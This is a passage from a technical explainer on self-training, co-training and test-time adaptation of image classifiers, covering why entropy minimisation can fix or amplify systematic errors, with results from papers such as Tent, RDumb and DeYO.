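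The proof starts with a student that never changes its answer between neighbours and keeps the teacher's wrong label on a set V of inputs. This student must also be wrong on all of V's neighbours in the same class. By expansion, V has so many of these neighbours that the ones with correct pseudo-labels outnumber V. The student therefore disagrees with more pseudo-labels by keeping the mistakes in V than by correcting them. The argument works only while V contains more than a fraction e/(c − 1) of the inputs, which is 2% in the example. A similar argument limits errors on inputs the teacher labelled correctly to another 2%, which gives the 4%.

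The company's 110 invoices show how the conditions exclude systematic errors. All of them belong to the class "day first", and the teacher is wrong on 26 (24%), which meets the requirement of less than a third. But the 10 invoices from the smaller supplier have no neighbours outside their own group, so adding their neighbours doesn't enlarge the set. The expansion factor is therefore 1, when it must be more than 3. With two groups of 100, the teacher is wrong on 40% of the class, so the error requirement fails as well.

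Wei and colleagues note that one version of the theorem needs expansion only for sets of wrongly labelled inputs. In that version, isolated groups do no harm if the teacher labels them correctly, but the company would need the true labels to know which groups those are. Stronger alterations give each input more neighbours and so raise c, but alterations that are too strong turn inputs of one class into another and raise μ.

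Guarantees for simpler models have similar limits. The survey *Self-Training* (2022) describes a guarantee that unlabelled data reduces the number of labels a linear classifier needs, provided the first model is good enough.

### Correcting a teacher's labels

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) studies a strong student that learns from a weaker teacher. The paper uses the term "pseudo-label correction" for cases where the student makes fewer errors than the labels it trained on. For film reviews, the teacher was a crude rule that compared how often "incredible" and "horrible" occurred. It labelled a review positive if "incredible" was more frequent, negative if "horrible" was, and otherwise gave no label.

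Whether a student improves on this rule depends on what it can represent. A student that gives every word its own weight can copy the rule exactly, including its mistakes, by ignoring all words except those two. Lang and colleagues instead used a student that works from a pretrained network's summary of the whole review. This student cannot easily single out the positive reviews that contain "horrible" without also misclassifying other reviews.

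Their theorem considers one class at a time. Let α be the share of that class the teacher labels wrongly, which must be below one half, and d the share on which student and teacher disagree. The number c now measures how well the correctly labelled inputs connect to the wrongly labelled ones. Roughly, any large enough set containing a share s of the correctly labelled inputs must have neighbours among at least a share cs of the wrongly labelled ones. If the student also gives every input the same answer as its neighbours and d is not too large, its true error is at most

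d + α(1 − 1.5c).

For α = 20%, d = 20% and c = 0.9, the limit is 13%, so the student must be better than its teacher. If the teacher's mistakes form a group with no correctly labelled neighbours, c is 0 and the limit is 40%. This limit is the sum of d and α and holds for any student, so the theorem does not guarantee any correction.

On real reviews, the teacher was wrong on 11% of the negative reviews containing one of the two words, and the student on only 4% in the worst of five runs. But among positive reviews containing one of the words, the teacher was wrong on 33% and the student on 35%. Lang and colleagues measured c at 0.85 for negative reviews but only 0.50 for positive ones. They used correctly labelled reviews to measure it, so a company with only unlabelled data could not run the same check.

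### Co-training

A second model that makes different mistakes can supply some of the information a single model lacks. *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training* (Blum and Mitchell, 1998) introduced co-training, in which two classifiers use different parts of each input and label examples for each other. The task in the paper was to find the home pages of university courses. One classifier used the words on a page, and the other used the words in links pointing to it.

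The theory assumes that each view is enough to determine the label, and that the two views are independent once the label is known. Suppose the page classifier misses 40% of course pages and wrongly flags 30% of other pages. Because the views are independent, the link words carry no information about which course pages it missed. The page classifier's systematic mistakes therefore act as random noise in the link classifier's training labels. This noise is tolerable as long as the two error rates add up to less than 100%, and here they add up to 70%. With enough unlabelled pages, the link classifier can then become as accurate as desired, if its family of rules can be learned despite random noise.

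Blum and Mitchell remark that their theorem makes the independence assumption look less plausible, because if the assumption held exactly, the unlabelled pages alone would narrow the possible labellings to the true one, its opposite, and the two that give every page the same label.

Blum and Mitchell tested the method on 1,051 pages from four computer science departments, with only 12 labelled. In each of 30 rounds, each classifier labelled one page as a course page and three as not, choosing the pages it was most confident about. The combined classifiers' error rate fell from 11.1% to 5.0%, averaged over five splits of the data. The page classifier's error rate fell from 12.9% to 6.2%, but the link classifier's fell only from 12.4% to 11.6%. They suggest the link classifier may have improved less because links contain too few words.

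*Pseudo-Labels as Rewards, Not Targets* (2026) also uses differences between models. It trains a speech recogniser by sampling several transcripts from the student and rewarding those closest to a teacher's transcript. Each sample's reward is compared with the group average, so if the teacher has one word wrong and none of the samples contains that word, all their rewards fall by the same amount and the mistake has no effect. If the student produces the wrong word 1% of the time, about 92% of groups of eight samples will not contain it. Samples that do contain it still get a higher reward, so the paper calls the mechanism "self-limiting rather than self-correcting". The method depends on the student rarely making the same mistake as the teacher, so it would not help two date readers that both learned from American invoices.

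### Semantic drift

Programs that collect facts from text were an early large-scale use of self-training. A user supplies a few example terms, such as five diseases. The program finds phrases that contain them, uses those phrases to find new terms, and uses the new terms to find more phrases. Semantic drift occurs when an ambiguous term changes what the program is collecting. *Reducing semantic drift with bagging and distributional similarity* (McIntosh and Curran, 2009) gives the example of a program that is collecting women's names, adds Iris and Rose, and then starts collecting flowers. Each new flower fits well with the flowers already on the list, so the list becomes more consistent even as errors accumulate.

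One remedy is to collect several categories at once and require that no term belongs to two of them. Murphy and Curran describe such a method in *Experiments in Mutual Exclusion Bootstrapping*. If the program is collecting flowers as well as names, a phrase that fits both is not used as evidence for either.

This slows the drift but doesn't stop it. McIntosh and Curran ran an improved version on about 16 million medical abstracts, with ten categories and five starting terms for each. They also added categories they knew from experience caused drift. On average, 90.3% of the first 200 terms in each category were correct, but only 62.0% of terms 801 to 1,000 were.

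Voting across runs did not solve the problem either. McIntosh and Curran ran the program 50 times from different sets of correct starting terms and ranked each term by how many runs had found it. Accuracy rose to 95.1% on the first 200 terms but stayed at 78.6% over the first 1,000. For long lists, a filter that compared each new term with the earliest and most recent terms on the list worked better, improving accuracy by more than 10%. A term that resembles only the recent ones is a sign of drift, because the earliest terms are closest to those a person chose.

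Coupled learning adds more kinds of constraint. The Coupled Pattern Learner, introduced in 2009, learns many categories and relations together and checks them against rules written by people. For example, every coach must be a person, and the relation "chief executive of" must connect a person to a company. The second rule catches the error if the program lists a city as a company's chief executive, but not if it lists the wrong person.

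### Many rounds of self-training

Repeated self-training can also damage a model whose only initial errors come from random noise. In *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts*, Wu, Yang and Sun (2026) analysed linear regression with more features than training examples. The first model learns from noisy labels, and each later model learns from fresh inputs labelled by its predecessor. With so few examples, each later model can recover only part of what its predecessor learned. It keeps most of any pattern along directions in which the inputs vary a lot, and loses more of everything else. Noise is spread over all directions, so most of it disappears quickly, while the true pattern fades slowly.

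Suppose there are twice as many features as examples, and the true pattern lies along a direction in which the inputs have 25 times as much variance as in any other. Each fit then keeps 25/26 of the pattern, or 96%, while the error from noise roughly halves at first. If the pattern's strength and the variance of the label noise are both 1, the formulas of Wu and colleagues give these squared errors:

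| Rounds of self-training | Error from lost pattern | Error from noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 1.04 | 1.07 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.18 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.79 | 0.12 | 0.91 |

Two rounds are best here. With unlimited rounds, the model predicts zero for every input and has an error of 25. Wu and colleagues also saw error fall and then rise in an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 with moderate label noise. *The Effect of Optimal Self-Distillation in Noisy Gaussian Mixture Model* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for a simple classifier. Under some conditions, unlimited rounds reduce it to random guessing. Under the others, it remains better than guessing but worse than the best achievable.

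Wu and colleagues call the growing part of the error systematic, by which they mean the loss of a correct pattern, not a wrong answer the model consistently prefers. In their formulas, how much of a pattern a student keeps depends on the inputs, not on whether the teacher was right. A wrong pattern along the same strong direction would therefore also keep 96% of its strength in each round, while the noise around it disappeared.

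The amount of training within each round also matters. *Iterative Self-Learning for Expressive Text-to-Speech Synthesis* (2026) compared 3, 10 and 50 passes over the data between labelling steps. In one test on finding the words a speaker emphasises, 50 passes cut the pseudo-labels' F1 score, which combines missed words and false alarms, from about 0.45 to 0.24. Ten passes gave the most reliable results. Longer training gives a student more chance to fit individual mistakes in the pseudo-labels that it would otherwise have smoothed over.

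Wu and colleagues derive an estimate of the error after each round, which can be used to choose when to stop. It needs only the original noisy labelled examples and the inputs used since, and it assumes that the same rule determines the correct answers throughout. The company could use it to stop before the model loses its ability to read American dates, but could not detect from its American labels that the Spanish ones were wrong from the first round.

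## Adapting image classifiers while they are in use

An image classifier can also learn from deployment data one batch at a time, while it makes predictions. Researchers usually test this on deliberately damaged photographs. ImageNet-C is made from the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. It applies 15 types of corruption, such as noise, blur, fog and heavy compression, each at five levels of severity. CIFAR-10-C applies the same types of corruption to the CIFAR-10 test images.

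A classifier that mistakes one foggy car for a boat will probably make the same mistake with the next, because fog affects every image. Such errors are systematic, since they recur on similar inputs, but adaptation removes many of them.

### Recomputing normalisation statistics

A deep network computes many intermediate quantities, called features, between the pixels and the answer. Batch normalisation layers, which are common in image classifiers, keep features on a standard scale by subtracting each one's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. A frozen network uses the means and standard deviations of its source data. In *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020) recomputed both from the corrupted test images and changed nothing else.

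The invoices show why this can help. Suppose one feature measures the ink on the left side of a digit, and on scans from the old machine its value is 2 for the digit 3 and 6 for the digit 8. If both digits are equally common, the mean is 4 and the standard deviation is 2, so normalisation turns the values into −1 and +1, and the later layers classify negative values as 3s and positive values as 8s. A new scanner produces greyer images, which raises the values to 6 and 8. Normalised with the old mean and standard deviation, they become +1 and +2, so the model classifies every 3 as an 8. Recomputing the statistics on the new scans gives a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 1, which turns the values back into −1 and +1.

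This corrects a systematic error without labels because the new scanner shifted and squeezed the feature but kept the 3s and 8s separate and in the same order. The method assumes that the scanner changed and the mix of digits did not. If the old scanner were still in use and the values 6 and 8 came from 8s with thin and thick strokes, the same recalculation would turn correct answers into wrong ones. It also cannot help with the Spanish dates, because the model reads their digits correctly and is wrong only about which number is the month.

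On ImageNet-C, new statistics raised the accuracy of ResNet-50, a widely used network, from 39.2% to 50.7%. Batches of only eight images gave 48.6% when Schneider and colleagues blended old and new statistics. For a batch of n images, the blended mean is

N/(N + n) × source mean + n/(N + n) × batch mean,

where a larger N gives the source data more weight. The benefit may depend on how much a model has already seen. For the largest model they tested, which had trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images, the new statistics made the results slightly worse.

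### Training on an auxiliary task

*Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2019) adapts a network by giving it a second task that needs no human labels. Before deployment, the network learns both to recognise objects and to tell whether an image has been turned by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. The two tasks share the early layers. When a new image arrives, the method makes randomly cropped and flipped copies, rotates them, and trains the network for ten steps to predict the rotation. The network then classifies the image with the adjusted layers and discards the adjustment. An online version takes one step per image and keeps the changes.

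Improving rotation prediction improves recognition only if both tasks benefit from similar changes to the shared layers. Each task has a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises its loss fastest. Sun and colleagues proved for a class of simple models that a small enough training step on an auxiliary task, such as rotation prediction, also lowers the main task's loss when the two gradients point in sufficiently similar directions. Across 75 corrupted test sets, the correlation between gradient similarity and improvement in recognition was 0.93. However, the main task's gradient depends on the true label, so a company cannot check this condition on its unlabelled deployment data.

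The benefit of test-time training depends on the choice of task. On video frames, training the model to predict image rotation raised accuracy from 66.7% to 77.8% on ships and from 15.5% to 21.6% on dogs, but left it at 70.2% on airplanes. Most of the airplane frames had black margins on two sides, which revealed the rotation, and an airplane in an empty sky can look plausible at any angle. *Test-Time Training with Masked Autoencoders* (2022) notes that the horizon alone reveals the rotation in outdoor scenes. It uses a harder task instead, reconstructing an image after hiding 75% of its patches.

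### Lowering entropy with Tent

*Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) minimises the entropy of the model's own predictions, averaged over a batch, and needs no second task or change to the original training. It updates only the scale γ and shift β that the normalisation layers apply to each feature after standardising it. These make up less than 1% of the parameters. When Wang and colleagues updated all the parameters instead, the result was never better than the unadapted model.

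One update goes as follows:

1. A batch arrives, for example 64 images. Each normalisation layer computes the mean and standard deviation of every feature over this batch.
2. The network predicts the class of each image, and these predictions are its answers.
3. Tent calculates the average entropy and how it would change with each γ and β.
4. It moves every γ and β slightly in the direction that lowers the entropy. The new values apply from the next batch onwards.

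For any single image, minimising the entropy of the prediction strengthens the answer the model already prefers, whether or not it is right. With two classes, let p be the probability of the preferred one and z = ln(p/(1 − p)) its log-odds. Gradient descent on the entropy increases z, and the gradient with respect to z has magnitude z·p(1 − p). This is 0.10 at p = 0.6, peaks at 0.22 near p = 0.82, and is still 0.12 at p = 0.96.

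Tent can nevertheless correct mistakes because the model applies the same scales and shifts to every image. If the model recognises most foggy cars, a change that makes it more confident about those can also change its prediction for the others from "boat" to "car".

### Error rates before and after adaptation

Wang and colleagues measured the error rates in the table, except the one for the unadapted model on ImageNet-C, which Schneider and colleagues reported for the same type of network.

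| Test | No adaptation | New statistics only | Tent |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, highest severity | 40.8% | 17.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-100-C (100 classes), highest severity | 67.2% | 42.6% | 37.3% |
| ImageNet-C, all severities | 60.8% | 49.9% | 44.0% |
| Trained on house numbers, used on handwritten digits | 18.2% | 15.7% | 8.2% |

Most of the gain on corrupted images comes from the new statistics, and entropy minimisation adds a smaller amount. Tent raised the error rate from 71.3% to 79.8% when adapting from handwritten digits to photographed house numbers, the reverse of the last row. A plausible reason is that a network trained on clean handwriting has no features that separate the digits in cluttered colour photographs, and rescaling its existing features cannot create them.

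Tent also brought no improvement on CIFAR-10.1, a test set that other researchers collected by repeating the procedure used to build CIFAR-10. Its photographs look ordinary, but models make about twice as many errors on them as on the original test set. Test-time training reduced the error rate on CIFAR-10.1 from 16.7% to 15.9%, which is only 16 fewer errors on 2,000 images.

Rusak, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning*, tested entropy minimisation and pseudo-labels on many more networks and reported consistent gains, including for models trained on very large datasets. Their best error rates were 8.5% on CIFAR-10-C and 17.4% on ImageNet-R, a set of drawings, sculptures and other artistic versions of ImageNet classes. On ImageNet-C, where a model's errors are expressed as a percentage of those of AlexNet, an early network, their best score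 was 22.0. Schneider and colleagues' ResNet-50 scored 76.7 without adaptation and 62.2 with it, but Rusak and colleagues also used much larger networks, so the difference between the two papers' results reflects network size as well as adaptation.

They also replaced the usual loss for hard pseudo-labels, −ln p, with (1 − p^q)/q, where p is the student's probability for the label and q lies between 0 and 1. The new loss gives less weight to labels with a low p. With q = 0.8 and p = 1%, its gradient with respect to p is about 40 times smaller than that of the usual loss. This protects against stray wrong labels, but it hardly reduces the effect of a systematic error that the student already predicts with high probability.

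Averages over all corruptions hide cases where adaptation makes a classifier worse. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) repeated such experiments on CIFAR-10-C and found that the benefit of entropy minimisation grows sharply with the severity of the corruption. On some mild changes of appearance, every method it studied did worse than no adaptation, and Tent did worst.

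### Small batches and batches of one class

New statistics are unreliable when they come from an unrepresentative batch. Suppose a batch contains only 3s, and the ink feature takes the values 5.9, 6.0 and 6.1. Normalisation turns these into −1.2, 0 and +1.2. Dividing by the tiny standard deviation makes a trivial difference between 3s as large as a difference between classes, so the model classifies the last one as an 8.

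A batch with a skewed class mix can therefore leave an adapted model less accurate than the unadapted one. Such batches are common. A motorway camera records cars for hours, and a company might scan all its invoices from one supplier together.

Batches of one image cause a different problem for Tent. The easiest way to lower the entropy of a single prediction is to give all the probability to the most probable class. This is harder in a larger batch, because a change to the shared parameters has to work for many images at once. In *REALM*, Seto, Theobald and colleagues (2023) ran Tent on noisy CIFAR-10 images one at a time, and the network soon predicted the same class for every image.

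*Parameter-free Online Test-time Adaptation* (2022) tested Tent at three learning rates on batches with little variety. Entropy fell as intended, but accuracy collapsed at two of the three rates, so the failure could not be detected from the entropy. The paper therefore recommends adjusting the model's outputs, one batch at a time, instead of its parameters.

Some later methods work without large batches. *Test-Time Adaptation by Causal Trimming* (2025) reports 43.5% accuracy on ImageNet-R with one image per batch and 43.6% with 64, compared with 41.8% for the unadapted model. The gain is nearly the same at both batch sizes, but it is under two percentage points.

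### Long streams

Early experiments adapted a fresh copy of the model to each corruption and stopped after 50,000 images. In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) built streams of 7.5 million images in which one corruption slowly fades while another grows stronger. They chose the severities to keep an unadapted ResNet-50's accuracy roughly constant. A method counts as collapsed once it does worse than the unadapted model. The table shows average accuracy on streams at three levels of difficulty.

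| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| New statistics only | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
| Tent | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| Rusak and colleagues' pseudo-labels | 7.5% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| EATA without its weight penalty | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| EATA | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| RDumb | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

Methods that train on their own predictions, such as Tent, carry each change into later batches, so mistakes can build up. EATA adds filters and a weight penalty to Tent, and RDumb regularly restores the original model. Recomputing only the normalization statistics is safe on these streams because each batch's statistics replace the previous ones.

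Shorter tests had missed much of this. Without its weight penalty, EATA looked stable on an older stream of 750,000 images, where it averaged 43.8%. The 2026 experiments on CIFAR-10-C also showed no collapse, but that result applies only to the stream length used. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) also describes standard benchmarks as unsuitable for judging long-term stability, and modifies two of them to make collapse visible.

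### Why entropy minimisation first helps and later hurts

Wang and colleagues justified Tent by observing that confident predictions are more often right. If this explains why Tent works, most of the improvement should come from correctly classified images. In *The Entropy Enigma*, Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024) tested this on ImageNet images with moderate noise. They removed the 45% of images that the model had initially classified correctly and ran Tent on the rest. Accuracy on separate images still rose by 10.5 percentage points, compared with 12.4 when Tent used all the images. When they removed every image whose true class was among the model's top ten guesses, accuracy still rose by 7.9 points.

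So the benefit does not depend on confirming correct answers. The explanation in *The Entropy Enigma* concerns embeddings, the lists of features from which the network's last layer picks a class. Each image is a point in the space of these features, and the training images of one class lie close together. Adaptation passes through two phases:

- At first, the embeddings of the corrupted images gather into tighter clusters that stay close to the training images of the corresponding classes. The last layer can then classify them more accurately.
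- Later, the clusters go on tightening but drift away from the training images. The last layer, which does not change, is no longer suited to where they lie, and accuracy falls.

Press and colleagues measured both effects on three families of corrupted images. The clusters became more distinct in over 98% of cases, whether accuracy was rising or falling. The distance from the training images hardly changed in the first phase but grew in the second, and the more it grew, the more accuracy fell (correlation −0.79). A user with only the deployment data sees the clustering improve in both phases. Measuring the distance requires the training images, which are often unavailable.

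The result also suggests that whether adaptation helps doesn't depend only on how many individual pseudo-labels are correct. Tent updates scales and shifts that all images share, so it can partly undo the effect of noise even when individual answers are wrong. Wrong answers on noisy photographs may also be scattered over many of the 1,000 classes. If most of them were in the same wrong class, there would be less reason to expect an improvement.

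*CAMA* (2026) studies collapse in vision-language models, which match images to text descriptions. It traces the collapse to image corruption, which makes the features of different images more alike even before adaptation starts. If the last layer receives nearly the same features for every image, a class with a slight advantage for one image tends to have it for the others. The paper proves that entropy minimisation amplifies this bias until the predictions collapse, and it proposes an objective with a guarantee against collapse.

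The network's weights cannot be used to predict the collapse in accuracy either. Press, Schneider and colleagues found that entropy minimisation makes the weights grow steadily in a simplified model. The weights also grew in a real network, but they grew explosively only after accuracy had collapsed.

### Choosing settings without labels

Every method has settings, such as the learning rate, and the best values differ between deployments. Researchers can try several values and keep the most accurate, but a company without deployment labels can't compare their accuracy. *On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation* (2023) compared ten adaptation methods and found that this makes settings very hard to choose, and that none of the ten handles all common kinds of shift even with well-chosen settings.

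*Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms* (2024) compared rules for choosing a method's settings without deployment labels, such as picking the settings with the lowest entropy or the most consistent answers. For MEMO, a method that makes a model's answers to altered copies of an image agree, these rules gave accuracies between 59.3% and 61.1% on CIFAR-100-C, compared with 61.3% when the settings were chosen with labels. The difference is small in this case, but no rule reliably matched the choice made with labels across methods and datasets, and the ranking of the methods could change with the rule. The lowest-entropy rule can also select a collapsed model, because such a model can have very low entropy.

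### Filters, flat minima and resets

Entropy minimisation is still the most common approach, and *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (2026) describes discarding high-entropy images as the standard way to stabilise it. The best-known example is EATA, from 2022. It ignores images whose entropy exceeds a threshold, usually 0.4 times the maximum, and gives more weight to those with lower entropy among the rest. A second filter skips images whose predictions resemble the average of earlier ones, so a run of similar images does not dominate the updates. A penalty also keeps the parameters close to their original values.

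The entropy filter protects against erratic updates from images with very uncertain predictions. Like the confidence threshold in self-training, it lets through confident mistakes such as the misread Spanish date, and EATA gives them extra weight.

Removing the weight penalty in the long streams showed that it protects against slow drift, but it isn't sufficient for every network. With a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, EATA reached 38.5% on the medium stream, compared with 42.0% for the unadapted model and 50.2% for RDumb.

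SAR, another descendant of Tent, drops high-entropy images and looks for flat minima. For each update, it moves the parameters a small distance in the direction that raises the entropy most, calculates the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original parameters. This favours regions where the entropy stays low even if the parameters change a little, so one noisy batch does less damage.

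Resets are the simplest protection against accumulated damage. RDumb uses EATA's filters without the weight penalty and returns to the original parameters every 1,000 updates, or 64,000 images. This sacrifices little accuracy because adaptation to a new corruption reaches its best accuracy after about 12,500 images. The exact interval made little difference in a preliminary test, where accuracy was 46.0% with a reset every 500 updates and 46.4% with one every 2,000. However, *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) objects that accuracy drops sharply after each reset and that no fixed interval is likely to suit every case. Resets also can't correct mistakes the original model made.

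*Dual Strategies for Test-Time Adaptation* (Nguyen Phuong, Nguyen The Minh and colleagues, 2026) presents DualTTA, a method that uses two checks to find confident mistakes. The first changes an image's style, such as its colour and contrast, which should not affect the prediction. The second shuffles the image's patches, which should change the prediction. If the prediction stays the same after the style change but changes after the shuffling, DualTTA lowers its entropy. In the opposite case, it raises the entropy, so the model becomes less sure of an answer that is probably wrong. On 50,000 noisy images, 71% of the predictions selected for lower entropy were correct, and 82% of those selected for higher entropy were wrong.

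The next table shows their accuracies on the most severe level of ImageNet-C. The ResNet-50 in this test normalises each image separately, and in the last column the mix of classes changes during the test.

| Method | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer | Vision transformer, changing class mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 31.4% | 39.8% | 39.8% |
| Tent | 20.9% | 53.0% | 52.5% |
| EATA | 45.4% | 62.4% | 53.6% |
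| SAR | 40.5% | 54.0% | 62.1% |
| DualTTA | 41.8% | 63.0% | 63.3% |

No method is best in every column. EATA, which is four years older than DualTTA, still leads on ResNet-50. But on the vision transformer, it loses almost nine points when the class mix changes, while SAR gains eight. Tent's low average on ResNet-50 includes both large gains and near-total failures. It raised accuracy from 29.2% to 49.5% on pixelated images but lowered it from 34.0% to 1.3% on foggy ones.

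### A betting test for when to adapt

All these remedies still reward low entropy. *Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching* (Bar, Shaer and Romano, 2024) uses a small example to show why that can harm a model that needs no adaptation. As in Ben-David, Lu and Pál's example, the inputs of two classes follow bell curves that merge into a single hump. The curves are centred at −1 and +1, so the best boundary is at 0, in the middle of the hump, and the predictions for many inputs have high entropy. Moving the boundary far to one side lowers the entropy for nearly all inputs, and the classifier ends up giving every input the same answer.

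Their method, POEM, tries to restore the usual distribution of entropies instead. It records the model's entropies on unlabelled source images. For each new image, it then calculates u, the share of source images whose entropy is no higher than the new image's. If the new images come from the same distribution as the source images, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 and averages 0.5.

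POEM then bets imaginary money that the average has moved. It starts with 1 unit and multiplies its wealth after each image by

1 + ε(u − 0.5),

where ε, between −2 and 2, sets the direction and size of the bet and depends only on earlier images. Suppose ε is 1 and the new images are harder, with u at 0.7 each time. Every bet multiplies the wealth by 1.2, and after 20 images it has grown to 38 units. If nothing has changed, the bets are fair, and the chance that the wealth ever reaches 100 units is at most 1%.

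POEM uses the same bets to adapt the model. For each image, it calculates a target entropy that would fit the source distribution better, then adjusts the model to raise or lower the entropy towards that target. When the deployment images resemble the source images, the targets stay close to the actual entropies and the model barely changes, so in the example with two bell curves the boundary stays near 0. When Bar and colleagues moved all the inputs up by 1, matching the entropies moved the boundary with them and essentially restored the original accuracy, while minimising entropy again made the model give every input the same answer.

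The safeguard covers only changes that affect entropy. If the model reads Spanish dates month-first with the same confidence as American ones, u still averages 0.5 and the wealth does not grow. POEM would then leave the model almost unchanged, so the model would keep misreading the Spanish dates.

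## Errors shared by whole groups of inputs

Test-time adaptation can correct for fog because fog changes every image in much the same way. Other systematic errors affect only one group of inputs, such as photographs of ducks on grass, while the model handles the rest well. To correct these errors, adaptation has to change the model's answers for that group without changing its answers for other inputs.

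### How a model comes to misread a group

The standard example is Waterbirds, a set of photographs that a model must sort into waterbirds and landbirds. *HSFM* (2026) describes its four groups: landbirds on land, landbirds on water, waterbirds on land and waterbirds on water. Most source images show a bird on its usual background, so the background is a spurious feature that a model with ordinary training tends to rely on instead of the bird. Researchers measure this effect with worst-group accuracy, the model's lowest accuracy on any group.

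A group can also be missing from the source data. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) reports results with the rarer groups present and with them missing. When 95% of the source birds had their usual background, ordinary training gave an average accuracy of 90.7% and a worst-group accuracy of 64.9%. When all of them did, average accuracy was 74.8% and worst-group accuracy was 46.4%, which is below the 50% expected from random guessing. In that case, nothing in the source data indicates that the bird matters more than the background.

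The problem also occurs outside bird classification. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) reports tests of models on four datasets after the link between the label and a spurious attribute was removed. The models' AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, fell by 0.10 to 0.25.

Consistently wrong labels also cause errors shared by whole groups of inputs. If a clerk enters the delivery date instead of the invoice date for every invoice from one supplier, the model learns to do the same. Held-out source data won't reveal the mistake if the same clerk labelled it.

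### Why confident mistakes can grow

A simplified classifier might add two scores. The bird's shape contributes +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and the background contributes +4 for water and −4 for land. A positive total means "waterbird". A duck on grass scores 1 − 4 = −3, so the classifier labels it a landbird with 95% confidence, which is enough to pass both FixMatch's confidence threshold and EATA's entropy filter. A duck on a lake scores 5, and the classifier labels it correctly with 99% confidence.

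Entropy minimisation pushes each total further from 0. For the duck on the lake, this increases the weights of both shape and background. For the duck on grass, it increases the background weight and reduces the shape weight, because the background supports the wrong answer and the shape opposes it. The formula z·p(1 − p) gives a pull of 0.136 for the duck on grass and 0.033 for the duck on the lake. The first is four times as large because the model is already almost certain about the duck on the lake. If half of the deployment birds are on the unusual background, the average pull is −0.05 on the shape weight and +0.08 on the background weight, so the classifier relies even more on the background.

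### Testing whether a prediction depends on shape

Lee, Jung and colleagues (2024) found in *Entropy is Not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* that confidence was misleading in a real network too. In the worst group of Waterbirds, the quarter of images with the lowest entropy had the lowest accuracy. Maps of the pixels that influenced each prediction showed that the network relied mainly on the bird when it was confident and correct, and more on the background when it was confident and wrong.

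The explanation treats an image as a list of separate properties, called disentangled factors, such as shape, background and weather. Some factors correlate with the label in both the source and deployment data, and others only in the source data. Entropy depends on the total score, so it can't show which factors produced that score.

Lee and colleagues call an image harmful if adapting to it brings the average scores of the two classes closer together. For a linear classifier, they prove that an image is harmful if

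ŷ v · (m₊ − m₋) < 0.

Here v lists the image's factors, ŷ is the predicted class (+1 or −1), and m₊ and m₋ are the average factors of the two classes in the deployment data. In the example, the classes differ by 2 in average shape and by 0 in average background. The duck on grass has v = (1, −1) and ŷ = −1, which gives −2, so it is harmful. The duck on the lake gives +2. Calculating the class averages requires deployment labels, so a deployed system can't use this condition as a filter.

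Their method, DeYO (short for Destroy Your Object), uses a substitute that needs no labels. It cuts the image into a 4 × 4 grid, shuffles the pieces and measures how far the probability of the predicted class falls. If the probability of "waterbird" falls from 0.95 to 0.50, the prediction depended on the bird's shape. If it falls only to 0.92, the water was probably enough to produce the prediction. DeYO minimises entropy only on images with low entropy and a large enough fall, and gives more weight to images with lower entropy and larger falls.

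DualTTA later adopted the shuffling test. Nguyen Phuong and colleagues compared both methods with earlier ones on Waterbirds and on ColoredMNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which colour is the spurious feature.

| Method | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | ColoredMNIST, average | ColoredMNIST, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 81.8% | 62.9% | 63.5% | 20.1% |
| Tent | 83.6% | 55.0% | 56.5% | 9.0% |
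| SAR | 82.9% | 53.6% | 58.1% | 11.8% |
| EATA | 80.7% | 52.2% | 60.7% | 17.6% |
| DeYO | 87.2% | 72.0% | 78.0% | 65.6% |
| DualTTA | 88.4% | 72.5% | 82.1% | 68.8% |

On Waterbirds, Tent raised average accuracy by almost two percentage points but lowered worst-group accuracy by eight, so the higher average hid a loss in one group, as it did with the two suppliers' invoices. DeYO and DualTTA improved both figures, but a large gap remains. For comparison, *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) lists a worst-group accuracy of 91.4% for Group DRO, a training method that uses a record of each source image's group.

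DeYO can correct some systematic errors because its designers added the knowledge that shape determines the label. Nguyen Phuong and colleagues point out that some predictions should depend on texture or fine detail, and in those cases DeYO's test may select the wrong images. The test wouldn't help with the Spanish dates either. Shuffling the pieces of 03/04/2026 destroys the wrong, month-first reading just as it destroys the correct one, so the wrong prediction would pass.

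### When self-training removes a spurious feature

Now suppose the classifier starts with the weights the other way round, 4 for shape and 1 for background. The duck on grass scores 3 and the duck on the lake scores 5, so both are classified correctly. Entropy minimisation now increases the shape weight by 0.08 on average and reduces the background weight by 0.05, so the starting weights alone determine which feature gains weight. The average entropy is the same for both classifiers, although the first misclassifies half of the birds.

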